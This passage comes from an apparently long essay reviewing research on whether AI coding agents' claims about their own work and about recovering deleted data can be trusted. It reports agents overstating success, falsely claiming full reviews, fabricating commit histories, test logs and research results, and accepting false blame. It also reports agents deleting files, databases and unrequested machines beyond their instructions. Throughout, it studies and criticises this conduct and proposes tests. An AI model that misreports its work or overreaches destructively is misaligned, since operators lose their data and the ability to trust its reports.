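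*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on a wider range of problems. Wrong answers in the conversation, whether from the user or from the model's earlier turns, lowered the performance of three commercial models by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In tests on smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%. One of the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used reasoning, so reasoning may not protect a model on harder problems as well as it did in the running total. Nobody in these conversations complained about the errors, so the experiments support the claim about mistakes but don't test the one about yelling.

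In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely accused agents of causing a problem with work that was correct. They built 365 tasks in which the agent's files contained good reasons for the existing set-up, but the fact that would settle the dispute was in an outside system. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that fact. Fourteen models ran the tasks in Claude Code. The share of runs in which a model accepted at least part of the blame ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 68.7% for the small Qwen-3.5-9B. It was 8.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 41% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

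Many agents then damaged the work, in 12.5% to 60% of runs depending on the model. In one task, a head of infrastructure blamed a website's security certificate settings for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol found that no replacement certificate existed and recognised that deleting the setting would leave the site without secure connections. It deleted the setting despite having this evidence in the conversation.

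Accusations from someone in authority led to more damage than urgent or emotional ones, so anger does not seem to be the main influence. Agents also accepted the blame and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs where the accusation was in the project's standing notes. Failure rates stayed low when the doubt came only from the agent's own earlier notes. The kind of pressure varied by task, so the tasks themselves may explain some of these results. Still, a calm message from a manager may be riskier than a furious one from a colleague, and Goedecke's advice about tone would not reduce that risk.

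Unlike the accusations in these experiments, Lemkin's was true. His agent correctly admitted the deletion but wrongly said the data couldn't be recovered. None of the experiments measured whether a correct confession makes an agent more likely to say that data is lost. Researchers could test this by deleting a database that has a working rollback, asking the agent about recovery in neutral, worried and accusing words, and counting how often it says the data is gone.

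The false-confession rates affect how strongly an admission of fault indicates that the agent is to blame. Suppose that an agent admits 90% of the faults it caused, and that before asking, the operator thinks it equally likely that the agent did or didn't cause the problem. If the agent also confesses to 3.5% of the faults it didn't cause, a confession raises the chance that it is to blame to 96%. If it confesses to 68.7% of them, the chance rises only to 57%. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) similarly argues that apologies could inform users if chatbots refused to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. In one of its examples, a user asked a chatbot why it couldn't provide links, and it cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse its sources. When the user objected, without adding any new information about links, the chatbot apologised, withdrew both reasons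 and said instead that its training data contained no web addresses.

### Whether to ask the agent at all

Benj Edwards, a technology journalist, went further than Goedecke in an August 2025 article for Ars Technica, *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes*. The Replit rollback was one of his main examples. His argument has five premises:

1. There is no lasting individual behind a chatbot's name who remembers what happened and can explain it. The program generates text from a prompt.
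2. What the model can draw on is its training and whatever text the host, the user or a tool has put in front of it. It has no direct view of the system around it.
3. Models are poor at introspection, so an explanation of why a model did something is another piece of plausible text.
4. A commercial assistant combines several programs, and the language model may know nothing about the others.
5. The wording of a question shapes the answer. A worried user who asks whether everything is destroyed invites a reply that confirms the fear.

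He concludes that a chatbot's account of its own errors and abilities resembles an explanation without being one.

The first premise is weaker for an agent than for a chatbot because the text an agent works from includes a record of its run. Unless the harness has condensed the relevant part of that record, the agent can read which command it ran and what the command returned, rather than relying on memory.

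Research mostly supports the third premise. Edwards cites a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour. The models succeeded on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones, which suggests they have some self-knowledge, though it is limited. Cooney and colleagues found that introspection was unreliable in Llama 3.3 70B, a model used in many earlier experiments on deception. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which chatbots judged their own confidence poorly. The researchers still advise asking chatbots how confident they are, because low stated confidence is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted.

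But whether Replit's rollback covers the database is a fact about Replit's product, so a model could find it in the documentation without any insight into its own workings, and even perfect insight would not reveal it. For recovery claims, the argument rests on the second and fourth premises, which hold only until the agent looks something up. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the newest models always looked up a second record when a count revealed it. When the only warning that records might be missing was in the search tool's description, they still acted in 38–81% of runs.

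The evidence for the fifth premise is mixed. Accusations led agents to accept blame for faults they hadn't caused, but the false statement "it is empty" made earlier agents more careful.

Edwards's warning therefore applies most to "Why did you delete the table?", which asks for introspection, and to "Is everything gone?" when the agent can't see the backups. The boat firm's owner would do better to ask, "Show me the exact command you ran and its output. Then list every backup you can see, and tell me which places you can't check." The agent can answer the first part from the run record and the second with a tool call. If it replies that it can't see the hosting dashboard, the owner knows to look there next.

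## How often agents' reports about their own work are wrong

Nobody appears to have published a study of how often agents are right when they say whether lost data can be recovered. A few studies from 2026 examine closely related questions.

The closest study, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), gave small open-weight models everyday tasks with a hidden hazard, such as freeing disk space, on real databases running nine kinds of software. After each run, the researchers compared the database with its earlier state and tried the software's undo feature if it had one. With default settings, agents destroyed protected rows on Cassandra in 62 of 432 runs, and Cassandra's automatic snapshots restored all of them. On MySQL, agents destroyed protected rows in 66 of 432 runs, and none were recovered, partly because the experimenters had cleared the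 log that might have allowed a rebuild. An agent that said "the data is gone" after every loss would have been wrong in all 62 of those Cassandra runs and right in all 66 of the MySQL runs.

In the experiment, Kaya and colleagues checked only whether the closing report described the damage, not what it said about recovery. Of the 739 runs that caused damage, 123 ended without a report, mostly because the agent had used up its turns. An automatic scorer flagged 49 of the other 616 reports, but 23 of those turned out to be accurate on rereading. The remaining 26 (about 4% of the 616) missed or denied the damage. The true figure is probably higher, because the scorer also let some misleading reports through.

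Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, placed agents in saved situations just after an error. They recorded in advance whether anyone could fix each error, then scored whether the agent fixed it, told the user and made false claims. They did not separately score whether the agent correctly judged that a fix existed. Other work is less directly relevant. Waghmare and Sufi rated tools, not agents' statements. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features such as undo and found that only 19 described a full recovery, but people mostly file such reports when something breaks. A rating guide in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) credits an agent that finds harm irreversible and clearly tells the user, but this rates how the agent behaves after reaching that conclusion.

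The best remaining evidence comes from studies of agents' work reports in general. These are relevant because the same model writes both work reports and claims about recovery, often in the same message, and some recovery claims, such as "I restored the table", are themselves work reports. An agent that misdescribes files it has just handled is unlikely to be more careful about a hosting dashboard it has never seen.

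### Unfaithful claims in ordinary coding work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to log publicly. They randomly sampled 500 sessions, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that described work. One author compared every report with the preceding conversation and tool results, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, but not merely because there was no test.

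By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The rate per claim is lower, because a report makes several claims. About one in five of the claims that Yang and colleagues could settle was unfaithful, judging by the accuracy scores of their automatic checker, FaithDetector, though they don't state this rate themselves. Some of those claims may have been true, because a correct guess that the record doesn't support also counts as unfaithful.

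To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers used a different set, made up of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Agents sometimes confess to faults they didn't commit, so the researchers compared each claim with the record and set aside 56 that they couldn't settle. The last column of this table applies the researchers' categories to the boat-hire firm.

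| Category | Share of claims | Example from the sessions | A similar claim after a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when some of the page's controls were unchanged | "The customers are back", after loading 9,000 of 12,000 |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A count of 14 to-do files when there were 10 | "The backup has 12,000 rows", when the output shows 9,000 |
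| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A rule about a tool's output that the user's own run contradicted | "Emptying a table also deletes the host's snapshots" |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix "already on that PR", which had been merged an hour before the fix existed | Last month's restore test, cited as proof that last night's snapshot works |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fall into two categories. In the overstated success category, 56 claims treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. In one case, the agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt. An agent that reports that data is safe because it sees a backup file is also treating an intermediate step as proof.

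Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, but one in ten cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the time users spent reading replies and writing their next messages. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions.

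Yang and colleagues warn against treating the 37% from these 435 reports as an estimate for the whole collection. The developers were early adopters working on public projects. The total includes reports with claims that the annotators couldn't settle, so the true share in the sample could be higher.

### Claims to have read everything

If an agent says it has looked everywhere for a copy of deleted data, people may stop searching. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested such claims with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks that require an agent to review a folder of files. Two tasks involve text (planning a software team's work and vetting mathematical proofs) and three involve code. The files fit within each model's context window, so the agent could have read them all. The prompts did not pressure the agent, and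 they asked it to report how it had scoped its review.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Despite this lenient rule, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A separate model then compared the agent's final account with the list of missed files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent overclaimed (reported work that its own run record contradicts) by saying it had done a full review. In another 27.5%, it did not mention the gap. The researchers call both kinds of account misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The agent admitted the gap in the remaining 19.6%.

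| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
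| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |

Models with similar totals can mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the gap, while Claude Fable 5 usually denied it. If the boat firm's agent reports "no backups found" without mentioning the hosting dashboard, the owner may still think to ask about it, but has no reason to if the agent says it has checked every place a backup could be.

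Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to delegate part of the work to helper agents led to more complete reviews. Depending on the model, 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

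These rates come from five demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The study doesn't cover the models Anthropic and OpenAI have released since.

### Problems that users reported

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 projects. They had a model find the points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did, and a second pass discarded cases the conversation didn't support. That left 16,118 episodes of what they call misalignment. Human annotators checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

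Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. In some, the agent said that an upload or a deployment had succeeded, and the next message showed that it hadn't. Some sessions may have contained several of these episodes, so at most 18% of sessions had one that the method detected. The count excludes false claims that no developer noticed or objected to.

The share of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but this is weak evidence that agents' reports were getting worse. Episodes per user message fell over the same period, so other problems may have declined faster. Inaccurate self-reporting was also more common in command-line sessions than in code editors (27% of episodes against 20%), and the later months contained more command-line sessions. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, neither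 rise was statistically significant. Of all the episodes, only 11 involved damage that was hard to reverse, so very few resembled the loss of a database.

Serious damage is much more common in the incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected. They started with 16,586 issues from the public trackers of coding tools and models, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand, 170 of which involved data loss. They labelled 86 of the 547 as deception (unsupported claims), including the false revert in issue 8549. They labelled 53 as fabrication (forged evidence, such as a fake test log) and 50 as false assurance, in which the agent confidently presented an unsafe or unchecked solution as sound. One incident can carry several labels, so between 86 and 189 incidents, or 16% to 35%, had at least one of the three.

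One agent invented a history of Git commits to explain a crash it had caused. An operator looking for a version to restore would depend on such a history.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among those 207, in the reports that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and misdescribed what had happened in 11%. One agent in the last group made up recovery steps, which is a false claim about recoverability, but Zhong and colleagues didn't count such claims separately.

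### Why the rates don't carry over to recovery

The misreporting figures from the four main studies (16%, 23%, 37% and 80%) are not directly comparable because each is a percentage of something different.

| Study | Result | Out of | How a case entered the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 37% had an unfaithful claim | 435 work reports | Random choice of sessions |
| Smyth and colleagues | 80% were misleading | 774 incomplete reviews | The researchers set the task |
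| Tang and colleagues | 23% involved inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 episodes | A developer objected |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16% involved an unsupported claim | 547 confirmed failures | A user filed a public issue |

Even within one study the choice matters. The misleading reviews in OverclaimBench are 80% of the incomplete runs but 55% of all runs.

Estimating the rate of false reports from user complaints can make it look too high or too low. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports and 100 of them contain a false claim. Users object to 20 of those, and to 60 other problems, mostly broken code. A researcher who samples reports gets a rate of 10%, while one who samples objections gets 25% (20 of 80). If the next version of the agent writes better code and the other objections fall from 60 to 20, the second researcher's figure rises to 50%, although the reports are as unreliable as before.

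The studies aren't independent either. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues built their categories from problems that Tang and colleagues had identified there.

Claims about whether data can be recovered are harder to check than claims about past work. If an agent says it read all 40 files, the run record can settle whether it did. If it says customer data can't be recovered, the run record shows whether it had evidence for that claim, but usually not whether the claim is true, because someone might still be able to recover the data through a system the agent never touched. Yang and colleagues left claims unresolved when the run records couldn't establish the relevant state, and many statements about backups would have been among them.

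Most of the unfaithful claims in these studies make the agent's work look better than it was, as do false reports of a backup or a successful revert. The studies are therefore reasonable evidence that agents make such false reports fairly often. A false claim that data is permanently lost, however, makes the outcome look worse. If agents tend to make their work look successful, that wouldn't explain the Replit agent's claim about the rollback, and might even make such claims rarer. OverclaimBench is still relevant to them, because an agent can declare data lost after searching two places and reporting that it searched everywhere.

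Most of the reports in these studies were written at the end of a routine task, whereas recovery claims tend to follow an accident. Kaya and colleagues studied reports written after damage, but their models were much smaller than those in commercial agents.

### A direct test

Researchers could use existing methods to measure how often agents are wrong about whether lost data can be recovered. As in SecondChance, every agent would start from the same saved state, just after a deletion, with the deletion command in its run record. The user would then ask in neutral words whether the data can be recovered, and the agent could investigate with its tools before answering.

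To test agents' claims directly, researchers would need to know before any agent ran whether the data could be recovered. They can show that a recovery route works with a restore test, but showing that no route exists takes an argument from how the system is built, which is easiest in a small system they built themselves. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of their 129 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and had to leave the other 57 as unknown. Researchers should exclude unknown cases and shouldn't treat an agent's failure as proof that recovery is impossible, because SecondChance had 12 errors with a demonstrated fix that none of its 12 models ever fixed.

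The test would vary whether a working recovery route exists and whether the agent's tools reach every place a copy could be. For the boat firm, the agent would have access to the hosting dashboard in only some runs. When the agent can look everywhere, it should find the answer. When it can't see the dashboard and finds nothing elsewhere, the best answer is "I can't tell, so please check the dashboard," whether or not a snapshot exists.

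Each answer would get two scores, one for truth and one for support. The researchers would score truth by comparing the answer with what they had established beforehand. A reviewer would score support by reading the run record and deciding whether the agent had enough evidence for what it said. The reviewer shouldn't know the right answer, because knowing it would make lucky guesses look justified.

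Suppose a team runs 200 such cases with two agents. One always says the data is gone, without checking. The other checks what it can and says "I can't tell" when it can't see everything. The results below are invented.

| Situation | Runs | "Gone" agent: correct | "Gone" agent: supported | Checking agent: correct | Checking agent: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy exists, and the agent can look everywhere | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
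| A copy exists, but the agent can't see it | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| No copy exists, and the agent can look everywhere | 80 | 80 | 0 | 76 | 80 |
| No copy exists, and the agent can't see the dashboard | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 200 | 160 (80%) | 0 (0%) | 94 (47%) | 198 (99%) |

An answer counts as correct only if it is definite and true, so "I can't tell" doesn't count. The agent that never looks and always says "gone" is correct in 80% of runs, because 160 of the 200 cases had no copy. The agent that checks is correct in only 47%. If 160 of the cases had had a copy instead, the agent that always says "gone" would have scored 20%. The agent that checks ranks higher on the score for support, as it should, and loses only the two runs in which it overlooked a copy and said "gone".

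Researchers who drew their cases from real incidents would face the same problem. Of the harmful incidents and attacks with known outcomes that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to recover from and 31% were easy to recover from. An agent that always said "gone" would be right in 40% of these cases, or 69% if the researchers loosely counted the difficult recoveries as losses too.

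An agent that always answered "I can't tell" would get full marks for support, so a third figure gives the share of answers that were both correct and supported in the 100 runs where the agent could look everywhere. The checking agent scores 94%, and an agent that always says "gone" or always says "I can't tell" scores zero.

It also helps to report how often each agent says "gone" when a copy exists and when none does. In the runs with full access, the checking agent says "gone" in 2 of the 20 cases with a copy and 76 of the 80 without one, so its answer helps predict whether a copy exists. The other agent's answer doesn't help, because it says "gone" in every case.

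Time limits on recovery would make the test harder and more realistic. By default, the database ClickHouse lets users undo the deletion of a whole table within 480 seconds. If no other copy exists, the table can be recovered one minute after deletion but not ten minutes after, so researchers could ask the agent at both times whether the data is recoverable and see whether its answer changes.

Twenty cases with a visible copy would be too few to measure the error rate precisely. With 2 errors in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Running the same 20 cases again wouldn't help much, because when Kaya and colleagues repeated tasks with a different random seed, the outcome was the same 94–96% of the time. A precise estimate would require many different deletions, spread across several kinds of database and hosting company.

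## Training agents to tie claims about recovery to evidence

A test in which the researchers know whether the data is recoverable could also serve as training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If each task began just after a deletion, and the score depended on what the agent told the user about recovery, a model could learn to look for copies before answering. OpenAI has described training for related habits, such as leaving a user's edits alone or admitting that a tool doesn't work.

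### What the agent should learn to do

When the boat firm's owner asks whether the 12,000 customer records can be recovered, a well-trained agent would first run every check its permissions allow. It would then report what it found, what it couldn't check and who else might have a copy. If a check failed, the agent would report the failure. For example, it would say "I got a permission error when I tried to list the snapshots" so that the owner has a reason to check the dashboard, which "there are no snapshots" would discourage them from doing.

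The checks themselves have to be harmless, so until the operator approves something more, the agent should only read and list.

Teaching an agent not to delete data is a different goal from teaching it to make accurate claims about recovery. Suppose an agent deletes something it shouldn't in 20 of 1,000 tasks and gives a wrong answer about recovery after half of those accidents. Training that halves the accidents also halves the wrong answers, from ten to five, but an operator who has just lost data still has a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer. People also ask agents about losses caused by a colleague or a failed disk, and the agent's caution with delete commands doesn't help in those cases.

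The agent also shouldn't learn to hedge every claim. "Recovery may be possible, depending on your backup configuration" is true after almost any deletion, so it gives the owner no information. It is also the wrong answer from an agent that has just listed a usable snapshot. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, includes a test for similar false caution, in which an agent avoids a task by asking for permission it doesn't need. When an agent is unsure whether data can be recovered, it should say what it doesn't know and how someone could find out.

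Hedging a claim about recovery doesn't tie it to evidence, as an incident at OpenAI shows. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. When it couldn't find them by name, it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working folders. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost. Saying "may" was fair if the agent hadn't looked for a copy, but looking was the obvious next step, and OpenAI doesn't mention a search in its published summary.

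### Why guessing pays

Models may give definite answers without evidence because their developers grade them in a way that rewards it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that has only learned to imitate text will make false statements whenever it can't tell them apart from true ones. For the boat firm, "your host has a snapshot from last night" and "your host has no snapshots" are equally ordinary sentences, and nothing in the training text shows which is true. Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but they argue that it learns to guess, like a student facing a hard exam question, because most of the tests developers use to judge and compare models give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

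The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is right with probability p expects p points from answering, which is more than 0 however unsure it is. Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants before anyone answers. The expected score from answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

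which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

Unlike the student in the exam, an agent can go and check. The last row of this table assumes that a check always settles the question and carries a 0.1-point penalty for the time and computing it uses.

| What the agent does | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
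| Answers at 70% confidence | 0.70 | −2.00 |
| Answers at 95% confidence | 0.95 | +0.50 |
| Answers at 99% confidence | 0.99 | +0.90 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Checks, then answers | 0.90 | +0.90 |

With no penalty, an agent that is 95% sure does better by answering at once than by checking. With the penalty, checking is better at both 70% and 95% confidence, and the two options are equal only at 99%. In general, a check that lowers the score by c points is worthwhile when the agent's confidence is below 1 − c(1 − t). So besides encouraging silence, a penalty for errors makes it worth checking things the agent is already fairly sure of, which probably include many of its wrong claims about backups.

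The right value of t depends on what the operator will do with the answer. For the boat firm, giving up instead of sending a $200 support request made sense only if the chance of recovery was below 1 in 250, which corresponds to a t of 0.996 and a penalty of 249 points for wrongly saying "gone". An agent that was 95% sure would then expect to lose 11.5 points by saying "gone". Before a deletion, the claim "I have a good backup" needed to be 99.8% reliable, which gives a penalty of 499. Penalties this large would make training difficult, because one unlucky answer would outweigh hundreds of good ones and the model might learn never to answer. A smaller penalty combined with an easy check gets most of the benefit.

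The 9-point penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking of the two agents in the previous section's invented 200-run test. The agent that always said "gone" was right 160 times and wrong 40 times. The checking agent was right 94 times, wrong twice, and otherwise said it couldn't tell. Without the penalty, the agent that always said "gone" wins by 160 points to 94. With the penalty, it scores 160 − 360 = −200, and the checking agent scores 94 − 18 = 76.

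That result depends on the mix of cases. If more than 90% of the training deletions were unrecoverable, always saying "gone" would earn a positive score, and a model could learn to say it without checking. Designers need to include plenty of recoverable deletions, even if these are rarer in practice.

A more basic limitation is that the rule scores only whether a claim is true, not whether the agent had evidence for it, so a lucky guess earns the full point. "I can't see the hosting dashboard, so please check whether it lists a snapshot" earns the same zero as "I don't know", although the first answer might save the firm's data. Training agents to make supported claims would need a separate reward for answers like the first. The agent should get that reward only if the run record shows that it had searched everywhere it could. Otherwise, it would learn to send every owner to the dashboard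 without searching first.

Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how it scores the established tests that dominate public rankings. They think adding more tests for made-up facts won't be enough, because developers will keep tuning their models for the established ones. A new test of recovery claims would have the same problem. If a model loses points for wrong claims about backups in one exercise but gains points for confident guesses in fifty others, it mostly learns to guess confidently.

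### Training agents to leave other people's work alone

OpenAI's longest-running work on data loss concerns what agents do. The company noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes training to address this, in which a second model played the user and made conflicting edits to the same project while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. The company repeated this training for its next models and, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), added instructions to Codex for the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

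To see whether this worked, OpenAI built a test of how well agents preserve a user's changes and avoid accidental destruction. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on this test and on a second test, where the agent must undo its own changes at the end of a long task while leaving the user's in place.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work while undoing |
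|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

All three columns measure actions, but they also show how often a claim such as "I've reverted it" would be true. If GPT-5.5 had ended every run of the second test by claiming to have undone exactly its own changes, it would have been wrong about half the time.

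GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions, but worse at undoing its own changes. OpenAI doesn't explain this. Rewarding a model for not reverting edits might make it reluctant or clumsy when it does need to revert some, or the two skills may have little to do with each other. Either way, users couldn't have predicted the second result from the first, even though both tests concern the same files and the same kind of command. GPT-5.5 improved after OpenAI had trained its agents directly on undoing their own work.

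The improvement was still incomplete. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue samples of its employees' real coding sessions, the model treated existing work as its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did. An agent that makes this mistake could delete someone else's files and mistakenly report that it had deleted only its own.

Some of the early gains also came from instructions rather than training. OpenAI had tested and released its earlier models with extra prompts telling them to be careful about overwriting things. For GPT-5.6, it dropped the prompts and tried to train the model to be careful instead. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 0.83 for avoidance, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same comparison. When OpenAI also required the agent to complete its task correctly, both models scored 0.44.

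Within days of that model's release, users reported that it had deleted their files. Willison (2026) reproduces the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. In most of the handful of cases the company investigated, the model had tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The users had given Codex full access to their computers and had switched off both the sandbox, which confines the agent to a limited area, and the automatic review of risky commands. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* also mentions developers who had lost entire production databases.

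Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that Sottiaux promised changes to the agent's standing instructions, a push towards safer permission settings and more safeguards in the harness. In August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), the company changed Codex so that a deletion command verifies its target before it runs. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that the company also used further reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. The last two articles are brief second-hand summaries. These measures make deletion less likely, but none is aimed at what the agent tells a user whose personal folder it has just deleted.

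The next model, GPT-6 Astra, avoided destructive actions even more reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated workplaces with e-mail, browsers and sales software, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of runs and GPT-6 Astra took none. When OpenAI gave both models a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, as it does by default for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol also took none.

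### Training and testing what agents report

OpenAI also rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't finish tasks that were partly or completely impossible, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* from August 2025. Earlier models had tended to make up information when a tool failed, so in some tasks OpenAI disabled a tool that the model needed, such as web browsing, or made it return errors. The boat firm's agent is in a similar position when it can't list the host's snapshots. OpenAI's model only had to say that its tool was broken, though, while the owner also needs to know where else to look.

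Two tests of GPT-6 Astra measure statements of this sort. In one, OpenAI gives the model a question that would normally need a web search while the search tool is unavailable, and counts how often the final message fails to mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The other measures how often final messages in coding tasks are misleading, including false reports of completed actions, of checks the model never made and of tools it didn't have. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's.

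These are large improvements, and the behaviour is right. But a tenfold difference could be a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%, which would mean very different things to an operator. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports, and ran both tests at the highest reasoning setting, without the standing instructions its products use to discourage such reports. The rates in ordinary use will differ, probably for the better.

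OpenAI also estimates how a new model would behave in ordinary use. It takes past conversations, removes the last reply, has the new model write a new one, and uses an automatic judge to label the result. In ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented the work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, and hid its uncertainty 10% less often. The company tested many kinds of behaviour without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the differences it reports could be due to chance.

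GPT-5.6 Sol was less honest as a coding agent than in chat, so a user who judged its work reports by its chat answers would have been misled. OpenAI saw it cheat on coding tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, it changed a draft paper to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew that it hadn't. When a user challenged the claim, the model found that the script had been given the known answer.

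OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. An automatic judge flagged minor misbehaviour, a category that includes overstated confidence and false claims of success, in 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of Sol's. Flags for deception and for concealed uncertainty both fell. The totals cover actions as well as statements, so they give only a rough idea of how much more honest Astra's reports were.

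Progress hasn't been steady. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its newer models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two of them they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced the omissions. Both tests measure what the models say, and their results are probably the most relevant here to recovery, because an agent that couldn't list the snapshots and doesn't say so leaves out the fact the owner most needs.

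In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its normal answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They scored the confession only on its honesty, and that score did not affect the answer's score, so the model was not penalized for admitting a fault. The model often confessed to faults that its answer had hidden, and training made the confessions somewhat more honest.

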